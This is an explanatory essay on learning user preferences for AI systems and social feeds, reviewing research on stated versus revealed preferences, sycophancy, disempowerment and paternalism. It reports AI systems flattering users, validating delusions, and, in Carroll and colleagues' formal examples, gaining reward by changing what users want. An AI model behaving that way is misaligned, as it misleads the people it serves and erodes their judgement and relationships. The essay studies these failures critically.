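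Most of the text measures were poor, so the results based on them don't show that people don't know their own minds. For instance, answers full of numbers and names hardly struck people as more factual. Chen and colleagues then tried another measure, based on how strong other participants thought each model was on each attribute. With this measure, people who cared more about an attribute did give higher ratings to models that others found strong on it. The effect disappeared when the researchers matched priorities with the wrong attributes. Part of the improvement may still come from averaging over many raters, and the models' reputations on the seven attributes were closely correlated.

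A statement such as "I want factual answers" may therefore help to choose a model for somebody, but it gives little guidance on how long the answers should be. Direct requests about length were more helpful for that. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, and those who had asked for longer answers gave it more. How they ranked the seven general attributes added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

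The reasons people gave for a particular choice closely matched how they perceived the chosen answer, but had little relation to its measurable features. People also perceived longer answers as more informative. Someone who picks the longest answer and says it was the most informative may be sincerely reporting an impression that its length helped create.

Personal information did little to help predict people's favourites. A model fitted to everyone's ratings put 65.8% of pairs of answers in the right order. Adding information about the individual improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model, also without personal information, improved it by 1.11 points. Adding demographic details and experience with AI made the predictions worse.

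Chen and colleagues did find stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, but the median participant had only six conversations. Estimates of a person's tastes from one half of their conversations were almost unrelated to estimates from the other half, and simulations showed that this would happen with so few conversations even if the differences were real. Two choices were enough in the lottery experiment, where the agent mainly had to learn an attitude to risk. But an assistant's developer has to separate the effects of length, tone, accuracy, format and much else, and what a person wants also varies with the request. In PRISM, for example, length counted for more when the topic was controversial.

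### The same words for different wishes

Participants in PRISM also wrote a few sentences on how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, coded all 1,500 of these texts. Truthfulness was the most common request, made by 49% of participants, and no other value was requested by as many as a quarter. The people who asked for truthfulness meant different things by it. Some wanted sources for every claim, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. A system that recorded only the word "truthfulness" would treat these people as agreeing.

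Many participants also distinguished what an AI should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction they could not have expressed by choosing between two answers. But the texts averaged 40 words and probably reflect whatever came to mind first. Coding them also required judgement, and two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately.

People mention different things depending on whether the question is general or concrete. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) counted themes in PRISM's general statements and in the reasons that annotators gave for particular choices in another dataset, HelpSteer2. Tone came up in 25.5% of the general statements but 3.6% of the reasons, and fairness in 11.5% of the statements but 0.7% of the reasons. Directness was more common in the reasons, at 14.2% compared with 8.3%. The two datasets had different participants and prompts, so the form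 of the question may not explain the whole gap. But fairness rarely decides between two answers about a spreadsheet, so a system that learned only from such choices would have no evidence that a person cares about fairness, even if they care a great deal.

### Personal models tested on the people they were built for

Companies usually personalise an assistant by putting a description of the user into its instructions. They could instead train it on the user's ratings. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, compared the two by bringing back 530 PRISM participants from 52 countries about two years later. Each participant talked to four models without knowing which was which:

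- a generic version of Llama, a language model from the company Meta;
- the same model with extra training on all PRISM participants' ratings pooled together;
- a version trained on those ratings that also learned a short numerical code for each participant;
- a Llama model whose instructions described the participant, using either demographic details or a summary that also drew on their past conversations and ratings.

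After seeing one answer from each model, participants picked the one with a personal code 31.8% of the time, the pooled one 28.5%, the generic one 22.0% and the one with a description 17.7%. Training on people's ratings clearly helped, but tailoring the model to each person's own ratings added little beyond training on everyone's, which fits the analysis by Chen and colleagues. The difference between the personal and pooled models was of borderline statistical significance at this stage and was not significant when participants ranked the models after longer conversations, though the personal model still scored 1.5 points higher on a 100-point scale.

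The poor results of the written descriptions add only weak evidence that asking people works less well than watching them choose. Some of the descriptions included evidence from ratings, so the comparison did not cleanly separate stated from revealed preferences. The models were also small by current standards, and those given descriptions did worse mostly because their answers were shorter. Longer answers did better throughout, with every extra 100 characters in an opening answer multiplying its odds of being the favourite by about 1.6.

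Participants also gave higher ratings for sycophancy, meaning flattery and excessive agreement. With length held constant, each additional point of sycophancy on a ten-point scale was associated with 2.3 more rating points. For specificity, the figure was 4.9. Training on the ratings had made the models slightly more sycophantic, and also more inclined to act like a friend. The average session lasted 52 minutes, which is too short to show how months with such models would affect people.

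When Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. Different measures of preference within the same session agreed less well. Participants' ratings and explicit rankings pointed to the same favourite model 69% of the time. Their behaviour, such as which model they turned to first or how much they typed, matched their explicit preferences in only about 30–39% of cases. With four models, chance alone would produce agreement about 25% of the time.

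Kirk and colleagues also had the language model GPT-4o simulate each participant, using that person's profile. The simulations reproduced the overall ranking of the four models, but they picked the individual's favourite only 32% of the time when GPT-4o held its own conversations, and 40% when it read the person's real ones. Simulated users may be good enough for comparing models across a population, but they are a poor substitute for asking a particular person.

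### What Twitter's ranking amplified

The strongest evidence that feeds differ from what users say they want comes from Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. In February 2023 they recruited 806 Twitter users, who installed a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets the platform's engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts each user followed. Users then saw both sets mixed in random order and answered questions about every tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

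The comparison with recent tweets matters because people who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets under any ranking. Compared with that baseline, engagement ranking raised the anger that readers perceived in tweets by 0.47 standard deviations, and by 0.75 among political tweets. It raised both partisanship and hostility to the other political side by 0.24. Readers felt worse about the other side afterwards. They also reported feeling happier, angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranking would increase happiness and reduce the other three emotions, on the theory that good moods bring people back.

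Users wanted the engagement feed's tweets slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's own experiments had found that engagement ranking increases the time people spend on the platform. So for political posts on Twitter, use and stated wishes conflict, as the model of an impulsive and a reflective self predicts. The audit can't rule out that some users enjoy the anger and prefer not to say so.

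Milli and colleagues then re-ranked each user's roughly twenty tweets by what the user had said they wanted. This feed was less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement feed, but almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side. The re-ranked feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side.

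Ranking by stated preferences does not necessarily show people more of their own group. Milli and colleagues cite a study of Facebook by Agan and colleagues, in which it reduced people's exposure to their own racial or religious group. People may endorse favouring their own political side on reflection, but favour their own ethnic group more by reflex. The small pool of tweets may also explain the difference. Engagement ranking had picked about half of the pool, which may have contained few civil posts from the other side for users to approve of. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, they removed much of the hostility towards the other side without increasing exposure to the reader's own. That rule adds a judgement about what a feed should contain, which did not come from the users' answers.

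Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the effect of people's wish to look good by asking them to build a news feed for an invented person. The 20 participants, aged 19 to 24, had said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The feeds they built were of higher quality than an engagement-based one, and the participants valued accuracy and diversity when building them. The study doesn't show how common the gap is, because the researchers excluded people without one. Participants choosing for an invented person may also pick the news they think people ought to read, which is closer to a judgement about what is right than to a preference.

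### Letting users set the weights

X's engineers decide how much a reply counts relative to a like. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let users set the weights, and applied them to the values expressed in posts. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each of 19 values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, such as caring, tradition, achievement and pleasure. Users weighted each value from −1 to 1, and a post's total was the sum of its value scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for that value. For example, a post with 4 for caring and 2 for wealth scored 3 for a user who had set caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5.

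In the first of two experiments, 141 people filled in a questionnaire about their values. They then saw their own X feed in two versions, one ranked by a value they held strongly and one in X's own order. They could tell which was which 76% of the time, against 50% for guessing. In the second, 250 people set sliders themselves. Those who changed one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who changed more than one recognised it 62% of the time. The drop came with the second slider, and changing additional sliders made little difference.

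The order of posts in the feeds people designed had almost no relation to X's order, with an average score of 0.06 (1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse). X's feed was strongest on pleasure and novelty, while the users' feeds boosted values such as caring and equality the most. People's slider settings correlated moderately with their questionnaire answers (0.39).

These numbers show that people can see the controls' effect, but not that anyone was better off or would have kept using the feed the next day, since each person took part in a single session. Both the sliders and the questionnaire also record how people describe themselves. A user who sets "caring" to the maximum may want more caring posts, or may want to be the kind of person who wants them. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also warn that people could use the sliders to shut out values they don't share, and suggest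 limiting how far a user can mute them.

### Helping people say what they want

If statements are weak mainly because people describe their preferences poorly, better questions should help. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe their ideal feed for the social network Bluesky. A language model then interviewed some of them, asking what the feed was for and raising cases they might have missed, such as how much sarcasm belonged in a feed of light humour. Of those interviewed, 48% preferred the feed built from the interview and 29% preferred the one built from their first description. People who got similar guidance but revised their descriptions alone showed no reliable improvement, so the benefit came from having the awkward cases raised for them rather than from writing more.

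An interview happens once, but tastes change and the feed keeps learning from clicks. *Compass* (Barua, Wang and Zhang, 2026) presents a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that uses people's behaviour to decide when to ask about their preferences. If a user watches several video game clips and then dislikes one, the extension offers to create a rule to avoid such clips. It also imitates the engagement that would teach YouTube's algorithm the stated preference, so the user doesn't have to steer the feed by hand.

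In a ten-day trial with fifteen people, some used the full extension, which prompted them to refine their preferences, and others used a version that waited for them to act. The prompted group refined their preferences 11.5 times on average. The other group averaged 0.14, so almost nobody in it used the controls. About 49% of the videos in the prompted group's feeds were ones they wanted, compared with 20% in the other group. The size of the effect is very uncertain with so few people, but hardly anyone has used similar settings on other platforms either.

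### What each kind of evidence is good for

The best source depends on what the system has to decide. Each source also has its own errors, and collecting more of the same data won't remove them.

| Evidence | Most useful for | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Considered choices between clear options | Predicting similar choices, especially where the person can't explain them | Context: the choices may not carry over to a new situation |
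| Clicks and time spent | Finding out what holds attention | Impulse; context, since people can click only on what the feed offers |
| General statements of values | Aims that everyday choices rarely reveal | Poor articulation; self-flattery |
| Requests about a specific feature, such as length | Setting that feature | Poor articulation: people mention only what they notice |
| Ratings of particular items | Comparing outputs that people can assess on the spot | Impulse, including a liking for length and flattery; context |

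Self-flattery is the least well measured of these errors. It plausibly explains part of the gap between what people say and what they click on, but none of these experiments separates it from a sincere wish to behave differently. The distinction matters because developers should discount self-flattery but may want to support a sincere wish to change.

People may also reasonably prefer a somewhat less accurate guess about what they want if they helped to make it. On a 100-point scale, participants in PRISM-X rated the acceptability of personalisation at 74 on average when it was based on what they had deliberately told the system, and at 53 when it was based on what the system had inferred about them.

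A system that uses both sources also needs a way to settle conflicts between them. Ellis and Huang gave agents both a subject's choices and the subject's written instructions. When the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the instructions 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed them 49% of the time. Ellis and Huang suggest that the difference comes from the companies' training methods. If so, how much a person's instructions outweigh their past choices depends partly on which company's model they use.

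## Best interests and the limits of user approval

Choices, instructions and ratings are evidence of what a person wants. A developer who collected them without error and resolved every conflict between them would still not know whether giving people what they want is good for them. Suppose a woman quarrels with her sister and asks an AI assistant whether she was in the right. The assistant tells her she was, and she gives the reply a thumbs-up and doesn't ring her sister. Whether the assistant served her well depends on what makes something good for a person, and philosophers disagree about that.

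### Four accounts of a person's good

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, and only pain is bad. The reply pleased the woman, but a hedonist counts the pleasure and pain over her whole life, so years of estrangement could easily outweigh one pleasant evening. Robert Nozick makes the best-known objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), where he imagines a machine that gives people any experiences they like while they float in a tank. Many people say they would refuse to plug in. If they are right to refuse, a person's good depends on what they do and who they are really with, as well as on how life feels. Hedonists can answer that people refuse only because they fear the unfamiliar.

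On the desire account, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. This account handles the machine example easily, since most people want real friends, and it is the closest to engineering practice. But people also want things by mistake. The woman wants to hear that she was right and also wants to keep her sister, and she may not realise that hearing she was right is driving her sister away.

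The informed-desire account corrects for such mistakes. The economist John Harsanyi argued in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977) that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. Peter Railton gives an example in *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and homesick, craves milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, that milk will make him worse, or that clear fluids would help. Railton argues that a fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids.

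The main objection to defining a person's interests by what they would want if fully informed is that the informed person would be somebody else. An expert on wine would want the rare bottle, but a novice who can't tell it from a cheap one gains nothing by getting it. Railton's wording avoids this because the informed self chooses for the novice, as an adviser would. A harder version of the objection, which David Sobel and Connie Rosati developed in the 1990s, is that such an adviser may not exist. To compare life as a nun with life as a gambler, the adviser would have to know what each is like to live, and living one might make it impossible to appreciate the other.

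A defender can reply that few decisions need so much knowledge. Lonnie, for example, is missing only one fact. The account gives an answer whenever all the well-informed versions of a person would agree, and if they would disagree, perhaps neither option is better for that person. This reply works for Lonnie and probably for the quarrel, but the account still offers little help with decisions on which people badly want advice, such as whether to have children or enter a convent.

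Gabriel worries that somebody could know everything and still want what harms them. This worry leads some philosophers to propose a list of things that are good for a person whether or not they want them, such as health, knowledge and friendship. The idea goes back to Aristotle, who identified a good life with flourishing through virtuous action. Such a list explains why something is wrong when people who have never had a chance to study stop wanting one. But somebody has to choose what goes on the list, and it is strange to tell a person that something is good for them if they wouldn't care about it however long they thought about it.

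All four accounts probably lead to the same verdict on the quarrel. Honest advice would serve the woman's happiness over the years, her wish to keep her relationship with her sister, what she would want if she knew her sister's side, and the good of friendship. Developers can therefore often recognise a bad answer without deciding which account is right, but not always. A man might talk only to an AI companion, enjoy it, and still choose it if he knew everything about it. He may be doing well on the first three accounts, but he lacks something important on most lists of objective goods.

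### Preferences as the wrong target

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should stop using preferences as the target of alignment. People construct their preferences from their values and reasons, partly under the influence of others, so a record of the preferences alone leaves out the reasons. Two travellers may both prefer the train to the plane, one because of the climate and the other because of a fear of flying. If the train is cancelled, they need different help.

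Preferences also change, and better information accounts for only some of the changes. A person may practise an art form to come to love it. Living in an oppressive home or using an addictive product may narrow another person's wants. The later wants are no better informed than the earlier ones in either case, so the informed-desire account doesn't settle which an assistant should serve.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that standard training does not really use people's preferences about their own lives. Raters usually judge whether a reply is good of its kind, such as which of two replies follows the instructions better, and developers use these judgements to teach the model a standard for its role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose doing this openly, by aligning a general assistant with the ideal of a good assistant. This assistant doesn't pretend to know what a person wants. When options are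 hard to compare, it helps the person make an informed choice without naming a winner. It puts the person's values ahead of a passing request, lets those values develop without manipulating them, and respects other people. The proposal still allows learning a reward function for limited tasks such as buying groceries, because people know how to weigh price against quality.

Roles have a practical advantage over theories of well-being, since a doctor can treat patients well without first deciding whether hedonism is true. But a good doctor also has to serve the patient's interests, and the same goes for an assistant and its user. Telling manipulation from good advice requires some view of what is good for the person receiving it, so under this proposal whoever describes the assistant's role must still decide what counts as the user's interests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think society should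 decide collectively what that description contains, but at present the companies that sell the assistants write most of it.

### What flattery does to people who like it

The quarrel between the sisters resembles an experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. They first measured how often eleven language models then in use endorsed what users had done. The models did so about 50% more often than people did. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. Readers had voted against the poster in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time.

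In the first of two experiments, 804 people read about a dispute in which readers had blamed the narrator. They then saw an AI response that either endorsed the narrator's actions or agreed with the readers, and they answered questions as if they were the narrator. On a seven-point scale, those who saw the flattering response rated themselves 2.04 points more in the right and 1.45 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

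In the second experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds with an assistant set either to flatter them or not. The effects were smaller than in the first experiment but in the same direction. People who talked to the flattering assistant were 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to repair the conflict. That assistant also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may explain these effects. In both experiments, people rated the flattering responses about 9% higher in quality, trusted the flattering model more, and were more willing to use it again.

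These differences are between a flattering assistant and a franker one, and no group talked to no assistant, so the experiments don't show how much the flattery hardened people and how much the frankness softened them. They also measured intentions straight after one session, not whether people later apologised. The later version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports three experiments with 2,405 participants and the same main result. The crucial finding for training is that people gave higher ratings to the answers that left them less inclined to make peace.

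OpenAI had already run into this problem with an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

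A modest change in the weight given to user ratings can produce a flattering model even if nobody wants one. Suppose the main training signal scores a frank reply 1 point above a flattering one, while users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings put the flattering reply 2 points ahead. With weights of 0.8 on the main signal and 0.2 on the ratings, the frank reply wins by 0.4 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering reply wins by 0.2 points.

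The checks before release failed because they relied on user approval, which OpenAI had also used in training the model. The company had tried the update on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update because of the users' response. In its first statement, reproduced in the post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company acknowledged that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since promised to treat flattery as a reason to block a release, even when user tests look good.

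### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

The experiments used disputes that the researchers had selected or prompted people to recall. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for similar harm in ordinary use by examining 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers, including the project lead, worked at Anthropic. The researchers count a person as disempowered in a situation to the extent that the person's beliefs about it are false, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Losing a skill doesn't count in itself, so someone who forgets how to steer by the stars but has satellite navigation is no more disempowered by this definition.

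The standard here is the user's own values, which brings the study closer to the informed-desire account than to a list of objective goods. A transcript rarely reveals those values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. A language model rated each relevant conversation from "none" to "severe" on three scales:

- Reality distortion potential is severe if, for example, the assistant confirms a delusion about a government plot.
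- Value judgement distortion potential is severe if the user systematically leaves moral judgements to the assistant.
- Action distortion potential is severe if the user hands over many decisions and actions across different parts of life.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion potential, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds each appeared in between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Rates varied greatly by topic. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up roughly 40% of all use. The average over all conversations is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone asking about their marriage.

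The assistant rarely imposed answers on unwilling users. Users asked whether they were wrong, whether a partner was manipulative, or exactly what to write, and they seldom objected to the answer. In cases of reality distortion, the assistant more often agreed with what the user already suspected than made something up.

Sharma and colleagues found signs in the transcripts that harm had actually happened, through reality distortion in 0.048% of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018%. These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message a week later has no reason to come back and tell the assistant. Some of the users who did return had sent a partner or relative messages that Claude drafted, and complained that "it wasn't me".

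The researchers then turned to a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a larger share of thumbs-up than the baseline on all three scales. The ratings diverged where there were signs of actual harm:

| What the conversation showed | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions | Above the baseline |
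| The user had adopted a false belief | Above the baseline |
| The user had made a value judgement that was not their own | Well below the baseline |
| The user had acted against their own values | Well below the baseline |

The low ratings are less informative than they look, because the researchers often identified the last two kinds of harm by expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation will naturally rate it badly. The high rating for false beliefs is more worrying. A user who has come to believe in a conspiracy, and thanks the assistant for revealing it, has not noticed the harm and so has no reason to rate the conversation badly.

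Users gave a thumbs up or down to whole conversations, so their ratings don't show how they would have rated a better reply at the same point. Sharma and colleagues therefore also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 answers to each, and selected the answer the reward model scored highest from larger and larger batches. The share of disempowering answers among those selected hardly changed as the batches grew. The reward model therefore favoured such answers less than the user ratings would suggest, but it did not reliably select against them. The prompts were artificial and the automatic grader was inconsistent, so the result is only a rough guide.

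### Raising the score by changing the person

A system that learns from approval can score well by changing what people want, as well as by telling them what they already want to hear. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The developers have trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction. Constant encouragement to eat vegetables annoys her, while soothing her worries about her health makes her content. The assistant therefore does best by soothing her and ordering burgers. Alice ends up satisfied, but this outcome would have horrified her when she made the original request.

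Carroll and colleagues formalise such cases by extending the standard model of sequential decisions, which has states of the world, actions, rules for how actions change the state, and a single reward function. They add the person's state of mind, θ, which includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences. The system's actions can change θ along with the world. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can score differently depending on which θ is used to evaluate it. If no course of action is best under the reward function of every θ the person could come to have, Carroll and colleagues call the situation normatively ambiguous.

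The main example is Bob, whose feed can show him conspiracy theories. Bob initially hates them and scores the first at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who scores each further one at +100. Suppose that showing nothing scores 0. If the feed adds up Bob's reactions as they occur, then over three steps it gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 by converting him and 0 by leaving him alone. Converting him gives the higher total from the third step onwards. If the final Bob instead scores the whole history in retrospect, the −100 disappears, and converting him scores higher even when there is only one step.

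A theorem in the paper covers simple cases with two states of mind, where a person who moves from the first to the second cannot return. If the system can get a higher average reward per step in the second state than it ever could in the first, then over a long enough period every optimal strategy changes the person, because the system loses reward once but gains it repeatedly. If converting Bob lost the system 100 points and then brought in only 1 extra point per step, the system would recover the loss after 100 steps. Having the system look less far ahead removes some of these incentives, but not all of them. Clickbait works in a single step, and the resulting loss of users' trust in the feed shows up only over a longer period.

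The paper compares eight ways to decide whose evaluation should count. Each has a drawback.

| Whose evaluation counts | Drawback |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | The system can gain by making the person easier to please |
| The person's at the end | Any change that wins final approval pays |
| The person's at the start | The system may hold people to views they would have outgrown |
| Those the person would have had without the system | The system can't help people to improve on them |
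| The person's at each moment, with no influence allowed on how they develop | Often the system can do nothing |
| The person's at each moment, looking only one step ahead | Clickbait still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Those of one version that the developers consider correct | The developers have to choose it |
| Those of every version, each of which must do at least as well as without the system | If the versions disagree enough, the system can do nothing |

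Even serving a user's initial wishes can harm them. In a case that Carroll and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

In this scheme, standard RLHF most resembles scoring by the person at the end, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer can win by being better, or by persuading the rater through flattery, an air of authority or omissions. The analysis concerns incentives and doesn't show that any particular product changes what its users want. A real system would have to discover the strategy during training, and the researchers chose Bob's numbers to illustrate the point. Their mathematics also can't distinguish good influence from bad. The same equations could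 describe a teacher whose reluctant pupil comes to love music, a change most people would welcome.

### Hindsight, follow-up and written principles

Developers can wait before asking users for a rating. If an assistant wrongly tells a shopper that a camera is waterproof, the shopper rates the reply well at first and badly after water damages the camera. Hindsight helps here because the shopper has learned the outcome and still judges cameras by the same standard. Both conditions also hold for people who regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. Neither holds for people who had come to believe in a conspiracy, so if asked a month later, they might just thank the assistant again. In the formal scheme, a hindsight rating is still an evaluation by the person as they are at the end. A developer could record each user's goals beforehand and compare the later rating with them, but that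 gives weight to the person as they were at the start, and risks holding Alice to goals she has good reason to give up.

Developers could also measure how people's lives go. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose that companies offer at least one opt-in mode of their assistants trained and tested for long-term well-being. They suggest following up with users after days or weeks, using established questionnaires such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and questions about regret or progress towards a goal. Such measures can reveal effects that user ratings miss. In a study by Luettgau and colleagues, cited by Anderson and colleagues, people readily followed an AI's personal advice but were no better off for it.

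The difficulty is turning such measurements into training. A thumb arrives within seconds and belongs to a particular conversation. A questionnaire a month later might show that one user's satisfaction rose slightly, after dozens of conversations and everything else that happened to that person in the meantime. Anderson and colleagues describe three ways round this, at increasing cost:

- Score each reply for features that psychologists associate with well-being, such as inviting the user to consider another person's view. Researchers would first have to show that these features lead to good outcomes.
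- Train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out, and use its predictions as rewards.
- Compare whole conversations by their outcomes, and prefer those that led to less regret. This needs many users who are willing to report back.

All of them require companies to learn more about users' private lives. Follow-up answers may also be sparse and biased. Anderson and colleagues accept these problems but point out that companies already affect people's lives by optimising for engagement and retention, without any such check. Life satisfaction is also open to Alice's problem, since an assistant could raise it by persuading people to expect less.

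Developers can apply written principles to a reply as soon as the model produces it. Anthropic trains Claude partly on such a text, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests, and to avoid flattery. Claude should not encourage people to rely on it except in ways they "would endorse on reflection." For example, a person who asks for code may not want to learn to write it, so Claude can supply it, but this changes if the person has mentioned wanting to improve. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it adds something to their lives and not out of compulsion.

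The test of reflection is close to Railton's adviser, and the passage on friendship is close to the ideal of a good assistant that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe. But somebody has to interpret the words in each case, and Claude usually knows the user only from the conversation, so it has to guess what the person would endorse. Companies also have an interest in how they draft and apply such texts, which is one reason some projects write principles with public input. And a principle has no effect unless training and testing enforce it. OpenAI notes that its written rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged flattery when it released the GPT-4o update. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's behaviour may not always match the constitution. The conversations in the disempowerment study predate the constitution's publication, so the study can't be used to tell whether the constitution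 helps.

### The charge of paternalism

An assistant that considers people's interests as well as their wishes may start to overrule those wishes, and there is a serious case against allowing this. Adults are entitled to run their own lives and make their own mistakes, and they usually know their circumstances far better than an adviser who has read a few paragraphs about them. Interests are also harder to infer than tastes, and in PRISM even a person's ratings over several conversations gave an unreliable picture of their tastes. Scale makes the problem worse, because a company that builds its idea of a good life into an assistant steers millions of people in the same direction, mostly without their noticing. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) support designing AI for human flourishing, but warn that such systems can push people towards a narrow set of values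 and justify this as benevolence. By Sharma and colleagues' definition, an assistant that replaced a user's values with better ones would itself be disempowering.

The opposing case begins with the fact that no assistant is neutral. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence from psychology and economics that people form many of their preferences while acting, choosing and even answering questions. An assistant that people consult every day will therefore influence what they want, whatever its developers intend. Developers who optimise for approval are also choosing an influence, one that few users would knowingly agree to. Societies also accept much deliberate shaping of preferences, from moral education to campaigns against smoking. And people who ask for advice often want an outside view. If the woman who asked about her sister wanted an honest opinion, flattery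 did not give her what she wanted, and the truth would still have left the decision to her.

Much of the dispute depends on what the assistant does with its view of a person's interests. Declining to flatter, mentioning the sister's side and asking what the user hopes to achieve are hard to call paternalistic, because they leave the user free to ignore the advice. The charge is much stronger when an assistant withholds information, refuses a lawful request about the user's own life, or steers the user without saying so. Askell and colleagues discuss a user who claims to be a nurse and asks about medication overdoses. Refusing could insult a professional, while answering could harm somebody at risk. They favour answering unless the context makes the claim implausible or otherwise suggests that the user shouldn't get the benefit of the doubt.

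Consent removes some of the remaining conflict. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that a user has authorised from goals that somebody else defines or enforces. Anderson and colleagues would let people choose whether an assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them, or challenges them. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or switch modes. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

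Consent works least well for the people at greatest risk. Somebody who is sure that the neighbours are spying on him is unlikely to pick a mode that would question that belief. Sharma and colleagues accept that in an acute crisis a person's immediate safety should come before their empowerment. This exception is paternalistic, but most people would make it for a friend. Alice presents a different difficulty because she consented twice, first when she asked the assistant to refuse her future requests for fast food, and again when she told it to forget that and order. A rule that users can always overrule the assistant gives priority to her later request, and makes it impossible for anyone to use an assistant to bind themselves. Before placing the order, the assistant could remind her of what she had asked for and why, but it would still have to order if she insisted.

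## How collective preferences differ from individual ones

Alice's case raised the questions of what she wanted and what was good for her. Many systems also make decisions that affect other people, and answering these questions for each person separately doesn't settle those decisions. People often want one thing for themselves and think another would be best for everyone. Assistants that each serve one user can interfere with each other. A group's votes can contradict each other even when every member's views are consistent.

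### Personal and moral preferences

Harsanyi held that a person's true preferences are informed ones, and that everyone has both personal and moral preferences. Personal preferences give extra weight to a person's own interests and those of people close to them, while moral preferences come from a serious attempt to weigh everyone's interests equally. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, describes the thought experiment Harsanyi used to work out what moral preferences favour. A person chooses between societies, knowing that they have an equal chance of becoming any member of the one they choose and would take on that member's tastes as well as their circumstances. Harsanyi argued that a rational chooser would pick the society with the highest expected utility, which is the one with the highest average utility because the chances are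 equal.

Suppose each society has ten members. In one, nine members have a utility of 10 and the tenth has 0, for an average of 9. In the other, all ten have 8. Harsanyi's chooser picks the first. Under a rule associated with the philosopher John Rawls, the better society is the one whose worst-off member is better off, which is the second. Two impartial people can therefore disagree about what is best for all.

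Harsanyi's rule also requires comparing one person's utility with another's. Heath reports that most economists consider such comparisons meaningless, because people's choices show how much they value some things relative to others but don't put two people on the same scale. A reward model's scores don't provide that scale either, because they reflect only how reliably raters choose one option over another.

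Harsanyi wanted to leave out foolish preferences, such as those formed in strong excitement. Heath's own objection is that a person imagining being Paul must then choose between the calm Paul and the agitated one, and can do so only by their own standards. If Heath is right, a person's view of what is best for all always reflects some of their own outlook.

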